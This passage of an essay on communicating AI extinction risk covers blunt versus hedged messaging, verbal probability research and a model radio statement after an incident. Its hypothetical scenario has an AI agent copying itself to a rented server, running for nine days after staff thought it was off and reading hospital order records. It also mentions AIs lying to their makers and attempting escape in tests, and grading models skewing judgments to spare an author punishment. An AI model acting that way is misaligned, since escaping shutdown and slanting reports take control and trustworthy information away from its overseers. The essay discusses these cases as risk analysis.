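Hatz and colleagues could also repeat their survey. A third round would show whether local officials' support for regulation has risen since 2023. It could also test the effect of the shocks by having a random half of the officials read a plain account of the break-in before answering and the other half read it afterwards. With 500 officials, this experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 11 points, which is smaller than the jump that followed ChatGPT. A second experiment could show some officials Coxon's sentence, some Hubinger's figure and some the AI Security Institute's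 statement about missing safety methods, and ask each group which measures they would vote for.

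## Stating AI risk during a crisis

Someone who has to speak about AI the morning after an incident can't wait for better experiments. They have to decide how certain to sound, whether to give a number, which harm to discuss, and whether someone else would be a better speaker.

### Blunt or hedged

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide, and MIRI (2024) explains why it says so bluntly. It believes many people at other organisations privately agree but soften the message in public, so someone needs to say it candidly. It also thinks audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them. Above all, it expects the usual political process to weaken strong laws into useless compromises unless politicians come to believe that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, including their own children. To build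 a reputation for straight talking, MIRI accepts that people may dismiss it or stop inviting it for a while.

Many of its critics share the worry but not the certainty. Bayesian Investor (2025) called Yudkowsky and Soares's book "implausibly certain of doom" but thought readers ought to worry about its warnings. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, lists what the book leaves open: how hard it is to align a superintelligence, whether a misaligned one could actually defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds one. Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of dying at the hands of AI. If that conclusion needs a pessimistic answer to all three questions, a person has to be this sure of each, on average:

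0.995^(1/3) ≈ 99.8%

Someone who is 90% sure of each of the three answers is only about 73% sure of all three (0.9³). That is still terrifying, and Kraus adds that uncertainty shouldn't reassure sceptics either, since even a "small" chance of extinction is arguably too high.

Some people recommend *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* despite doubts about its details, because it makes more people worry about AI. Collier disagrees in *More Was Possible* because the right policy depends on those details. If a single AI will jump suddenly from harmless to unstoppable, studying today's systems is nearly useless and a halt is the only remedy. If several competing AIs improve gradually, people will have many chances to catch them misbehaving, and a halt would stop useful research.

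In the discussion under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill describes how blunt warnings about AI may have put off a potential donor. The donor took the risk of an AI takeover seriously and was rich enough to double philanthropic spending on AI safety, but thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI, considered that a dumb idea, and was annoyed to keep hearing it. MacAskill guesses that an article by Yudkowsky in *Time* was a big reason. This is only one anecdote, and another participant replied that anybody who really took the risk seriously would not find stopping AI dumb. MacAskill puts the risk of takeover between 1% and 40%, but has no firm view on whether the blunt message does more good than harm.

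The same discussion shows how a hedged message can fail. In his short review of the book, MacAskill had called the risk of AI takeover "enormously important", but Rob Bensinger of MIRI took him to be broadly content with how things were going. Bensinger later said the phrase could have been a polite way of describing a 1 in 10,000 chance. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris thought Bensinger's reading was unfair, but MacAskill partly accepted the criticism and added that "the current situation is f-ing crazy".

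By the end, Bensinger and MacAskill disagreed more about how large the risk was than about what to do. MacAskill said the option of slowing AI down would be extremely valuable. Bensinger said MIRI cared far more about whether governments should have that option than about whether the risk was 20–50% or much higher. MIRI has a milder request than a shutdown. It asks governments and laboratories to prepare an "off-switch" so that they could halt development if they ever decided to.

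A speaker can be blunt about what to do and honest about the odds. Someone who believes the risk is 95% should say so, but someone who believes it is 10% and repeats the slogan "everyone dies" is misreporting their own view, and audiences punish confident speakers who turn out to be wrong. A person who believes the risk is 10% can still say "this is reckless, and the government should step in."

### Number or word

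Bensinger's difficulty with "enormously important" is common. The best evidence concerns the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, whose reports use phrases such as "very likely" with official meanings. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a study that collected almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from the reports and estimated the probability each phrase conveyed. In every sample, their answers were closer to 50% than the scientists had intended. According to Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014), the panel uses "very unlikely" for chances below 10%, but the public's average estimate was 41%.

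Some participants could look up phrases such as "very likely" in the IPCC's table, while others saw the numbers beside the words, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that the share of interpretations matching the official meaning rose from 27% with the table to 40% with the numbers, so most were still wrong. Budescu thinks the official scale is partly to blame, because it defines the phrases much more extremely than ordinary people do. He recommends changing the scale to fit normal usage, always printing a range next to the phrase, and narrowing the range when the evidence allows.

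A speaker who wants to turn a 10% risk into a word has these choices:

| Who uses the scale | Word that covers 10% |
|---|---|
| Kent's chart for intelligence estimates | "Almost certainly not" (2–12%) |
| American intelligence analysts today | "Very unlikely" (5–20%) |
| IPCC | "Unlikely" (under 33%) |
| People in health studies, on average | "Rare" (10%) |

The last row comes from *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review that pooled several studies. All of these words sound far too mild for a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. But a speaker who says "very unlikely" might leave the public thinking the chance is near 41%.

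Kent used the name "poets" for colleagues who thought it was pointless to state probabilities precisely. He conceded that there are probably as many poets among readers as among writers, and that these readers won't take in an exact meaning however carefully somebody states it. During a crisis, many people will hear "10%" and remember only "an expert said AI could kill us". A speaker can serve both these people and those who want precision by giving the number and then explaining it in words, for example "about one in ten, so it probably won't happen, but that is far too high for something this bad".

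The period matters as much as the percentage. A 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year, but the two may sound very different. "1% a year" is easy to shrug off, although over 30 years it adds up to:

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

"10% within ten years" sounds more serious than the equivalent yearly figure, but may suggest that the danger ends after a decade. Nobody has good reason to think the risk is the same every year, since it depends on when developers build much more capable systems. The experiments on the IPCC's phrases for probability don't show whether people understand the ten-year or the yearly figure better.

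The ten-year figure is probably the better choice, because Hubinger used that period and people are already arguing about it. Whichever figure the speaker uses needs both an upper and a lower limit.

### Catastrophe or present harm

Campaigners have tested which AI risks move people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 using 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Respondents saw four messages at a time and picked the ones most and least likely to make them do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. Each person did this 15 times. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about extinction did worst overall, and were the worst or second-worst theme for most groups.

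This method ranks messages against each other, so it can't show that the extinction messages had no effect. With only three messages per theme, one badly written line could have pulled down the average for extinction, as an odd line about an AI therapist did for mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues work for campaigning and policy organisations, and part of their explanation relies on terror management theory, whose experiments have replicated poorly. They ran the survey nine months before the Hugging Face break-in, when the extinction messages may have seemed abstract because people had no real incident to connect them with.

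They recommend stories of present harm partly because vivid examples make people think such harm is common, whether or not it is. That may work for a campaign, but a speaker who uses such a story and wants listeners to form accurate beliefs also needs to say how often such harm happens.

Critics of extinction warnings worry that they distract people from the harm AI is doing now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read headlines about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently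 lower concern about present harms, which people rated as more likely than catastrophe throughout.

In the second experiment, however, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The larger third experiment found no such drop (+0.11). *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments also do not settle whether extinction warnings draw funding, expertise or regulators' attention away from present harms.

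These two pieces of research are compatible, since headlines about extinction can make people believe more in the danger without prompting them to write to a politician. A speaker who worries about catastrophe can therefore mention it without much fear of drawing attention away from other harms, but shouldn't expect it to mobilise people by itself.

Talking only about present harm can leave the larger danger unaddressed. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a disaster caused by a fairly weak AI may not lead to any action on superintelligence. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, AI laboratories could reply that they now need to build a better AI for defence. A law on chatbots and children won't help anyone switch off a runaway system. After an incident, it is usually best to start with the harm that occurred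 and explain exactly how it bears on the larger danger, as Engagious did with its revised script in its August focus groups.

### Who should speak

Company leaders start at a disadvantage because most Americans say they have little or no trust in them. In Trippenbach and colleagues' survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. But the company is often the only party that knows what happened. It makes sense for the company to publish the facts, such as which systems its model reached and when, and for someone outside the company to explain what they imply. This recommendation is a judgement, because the polls measure trust in companies, not how people respond to each messenger after an incident.

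The outsider's forecasting record matters too. When MIRI posted *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that Yudkowsky lacked a good record of predicting AI progress. A MIRI staff member acknowledged in *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)* that "respectability may be overrated, but credibility is not". A speaker who has made checkable forecasts on smaller questions can cite that record when a presenter asks why anyone should believe them.

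### A statement for the day after

In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* (2025), the campaigner Holly Elmore warns people who worry about AI not to expect incidents to convince others on their own. Somebody has to explain each one. Suppose a company that supplies hospitals uses an AI agent to order stock. On Monday, its engineers find that the agent had copied itself to a rented server, kept running for nine days after staff thought they had switched it off, and read order records from three hospitals. On Tuesday, a researcher with no ties to the company goes on the radio.

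A confident statement might be:

> "The machines have begun to escape. If we don't stop building them now, they will kill us all."

The claim is memorable, but the incident doesn't support it. If the company's logs later show that an employee told the agent to keep the service running whatever happened, the speaker will look foolish.

A vague statement might be:

> "This is a concerning development. There is a serious possibility of significant risks, and we need to look at them carefully."

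Nobody can ever prove this wrong. It also uses "serious possibility", the phrase that Kent's own board couldn't agree on.

A calibrated statement might be:

> "A company has found that its AI agent copied itself to another server and ran there for nine days after staff thought they had switched it off. It read order records from three hospitals. So far we have no sign that it harmed anyone. This shows that an AI system already in use can keep running when its owners believe it has stopped. It doesn't show that the system wanted to survive, or that a more careful company would have missed it. I think there is about a 10% chance that we permanently lose control of AI in the next ten years, up from the 8% I would have given last week. This is my judgement, because nobody can measure the risk, and I could be persuaded of anything from 2% to 30%. If the logs show that somebody told the agent to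 keep going at all costs, I'll go back to 8%. If they show that it hid the copy from staff, I'll be much more worried. Either way, companies should have to report incidents like this within three days and prove that they can switch off every agent they run."

The move from 8% to 10% is small because laboratory tests had already produced similar behaviour, so the incident was only a modest surprise. By Bayes' rule, it implies that the speaker thinks such an incident is about 1.3 times as likely if the danger is real:

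(10 ÷ 90) ÷ (8 ÷ 92) ≈ 1.3

The speaker can also work out in advance how much new evidence would change the estimate. If hiding the copy would be three times as likely in a world where AI will escape control as in one where it won't, evidence that the copy was hidden would raise the probability of escape from 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to 25% (odds of 3 to 9).

#### A policy for the whole range

The recommendation should make sense at both 2% and 30%. Suppose, with invented figures, that the reporting rule and the shutdown tests cost $10 billion over ten years and remove just one-hundredth of the risk. A worldwide halt costs $100 trillion in lost growth and removes nine-tenths of it. Each is worth its cost only if losing control of AI would do at least this much damage:

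| | If the risk is 2% | If the risk is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| **Reporting and shutdown tests** | $50 trillion | $3.3 trillion |
| **Worldwide halt** | $5,600 trillion | $370 trillion |

The world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year, so if losing control of AI would cost even six months of output, the tests are worthwhile across the range. The case for a halt depends much more on the true risk and on how much weight a person gives future generations. Someone who thinks extinction is worse than losing any sum of money may support a halt even at a 2% risk. They can say so, but should make clear that their view rests on values as well as odds.

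#### What the statement rests on

Parts of the calibrated statement have better support than others:

| Part | Basis |
|---|---|
| A number instead of a word alone | Experiments on the IPCC's phrases |
| A range around the number | Experiments during COVID-19, on figures that came from data |
| Starting with the incident | Small focus groups and a message test, both by campaigners |
| Saying what the incident doesn't show | Experiments on scientists who gave their own caveats, not on AI |
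| Saying what would change the speaker's mind | Judgement |
| The 10% and its range | Judgement |
| The recommended policy | Judgement, with arithmetic on invented costs |

### Losing the news cycle

An obvious objection is that the calibrated statement takes over a minute to read aloud, and a producer will cut it to one sentence or invite somebody else. The speaker needs a short version ready:

> "An AI system kept running for nine days after its owners thought they'd switched it off. Nobody was hurt, as far as we know. I think there's about a one-in-ten chance we lose control of AI for good in the next ten years. Even if the real chance is one in fifty, companies should have to prove they can turn their systems off."

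This takes less than half a minute and includes the facts, the odds, the uncertainty and the request. It leaves out the speaker's reasons for changing their mind, which can go in a longer written version. MIRI plans its work similarly, with "wave" content that follows the news and "rock" content, such as books and a website, that people can look up afterwards.

A frightening slogan may still get the most attention on the day it appears. Numbers can also spread, as Hubinger's did in September, but his followed Coxon's much starker post. A day of attention may achieve little, though. Trippenbach and colleagues studied online searches after the open letters and summits of 2023. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low, and searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when news stories linked chatbots to suicides. This suggests that the 2023 warnings drew headlines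 without much lasting interest, though it can't show that more careful warnings would have done better.

MIRI accepts being ignored for a while to protect its reputation, and a calibrated speaker does the same. This protects their reputations only if somebody later checks what each speaker said, which is a good reason to publish the statement with a date.

### Alarms that wear out

People may also stop listening if experts raise the alarm after every incident and the catastrophe never comes. Earlier AI warnings attracted ridicule. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that after prominent warnings in 2023, the editors of *Nature* called for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and *The Washington Post* quoted critics who thought the claims sounded closer to religion than research. But these critics thought the danger was speculative from the start and wanted attention for present harms. They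 were not reacting to a failed forecast.

A forecast whose date has passed does more lasting damage to credibility. The Guardian's 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* brought up Yudkowsky's old claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". The review added that a serial doom-monger can still be right, which is true, but listeners have good reason to discount the next warning.

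How much they should discount it depends on the odds the speaker gave. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that a speaker's odds are accurate and that the dangers don't exist at all. The speaker then warns of several separate dangers, and none of them happens. By Bayes' rule, the listener's belief that the speaker's odds are accurate should fall like this:

| Warnings that came to nothing | Speaker who said 10% each time | Speaker who said 90% each time |
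|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 47% | 9% |
| 3 | 42% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 37% | less than 0.1% |

A speaker who gives a catastrophe a one in ten chance can keep most of their credibility with a fair-minded listener even if it doesn't happen for years. Real listeners may be less fair and remember that the speaker warned of catastrophe five times and none came. The speaker should therefore say at the start that the catastrophe probably won't happen.

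Concern about extinction dipped in American polls but then recovered, so the polls don't suggest that warnings have permanently lost their effect. Coxon's warning also reached a very large audience despite the public mockery of 2023.

Incidents may lose their power to alarm people faster than warnings do. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that in about 2010 people expected the world to take notice if an AI lied to its makers or tried to escape. AIs have since done both in tests, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe the response as "a collective shrug". They expect each slightly worse incident to seem like old news. A speaker can counter this by presenting incidents as a series. Saying "This is the fourth case this year, and we knew of one last year" gives listeners new information even if the fourth case looks much like the third.

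Speakers also have to withdraw warnings that turn out to be false. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* had criticised the book it reviewed for never establishing that a capable AI must come to want things. The reposted version added a new Anthropic report that counted against this objection. In that experiment, models grading transcripts gave about 74% positive judgments when told that negative ones would get the author punished, and 3% when told the reverse. If the logs on Thursday show that an employee told the agent to keep running, the researcher on the radio should likewise go back to the same programme, say so, and return to 8%.
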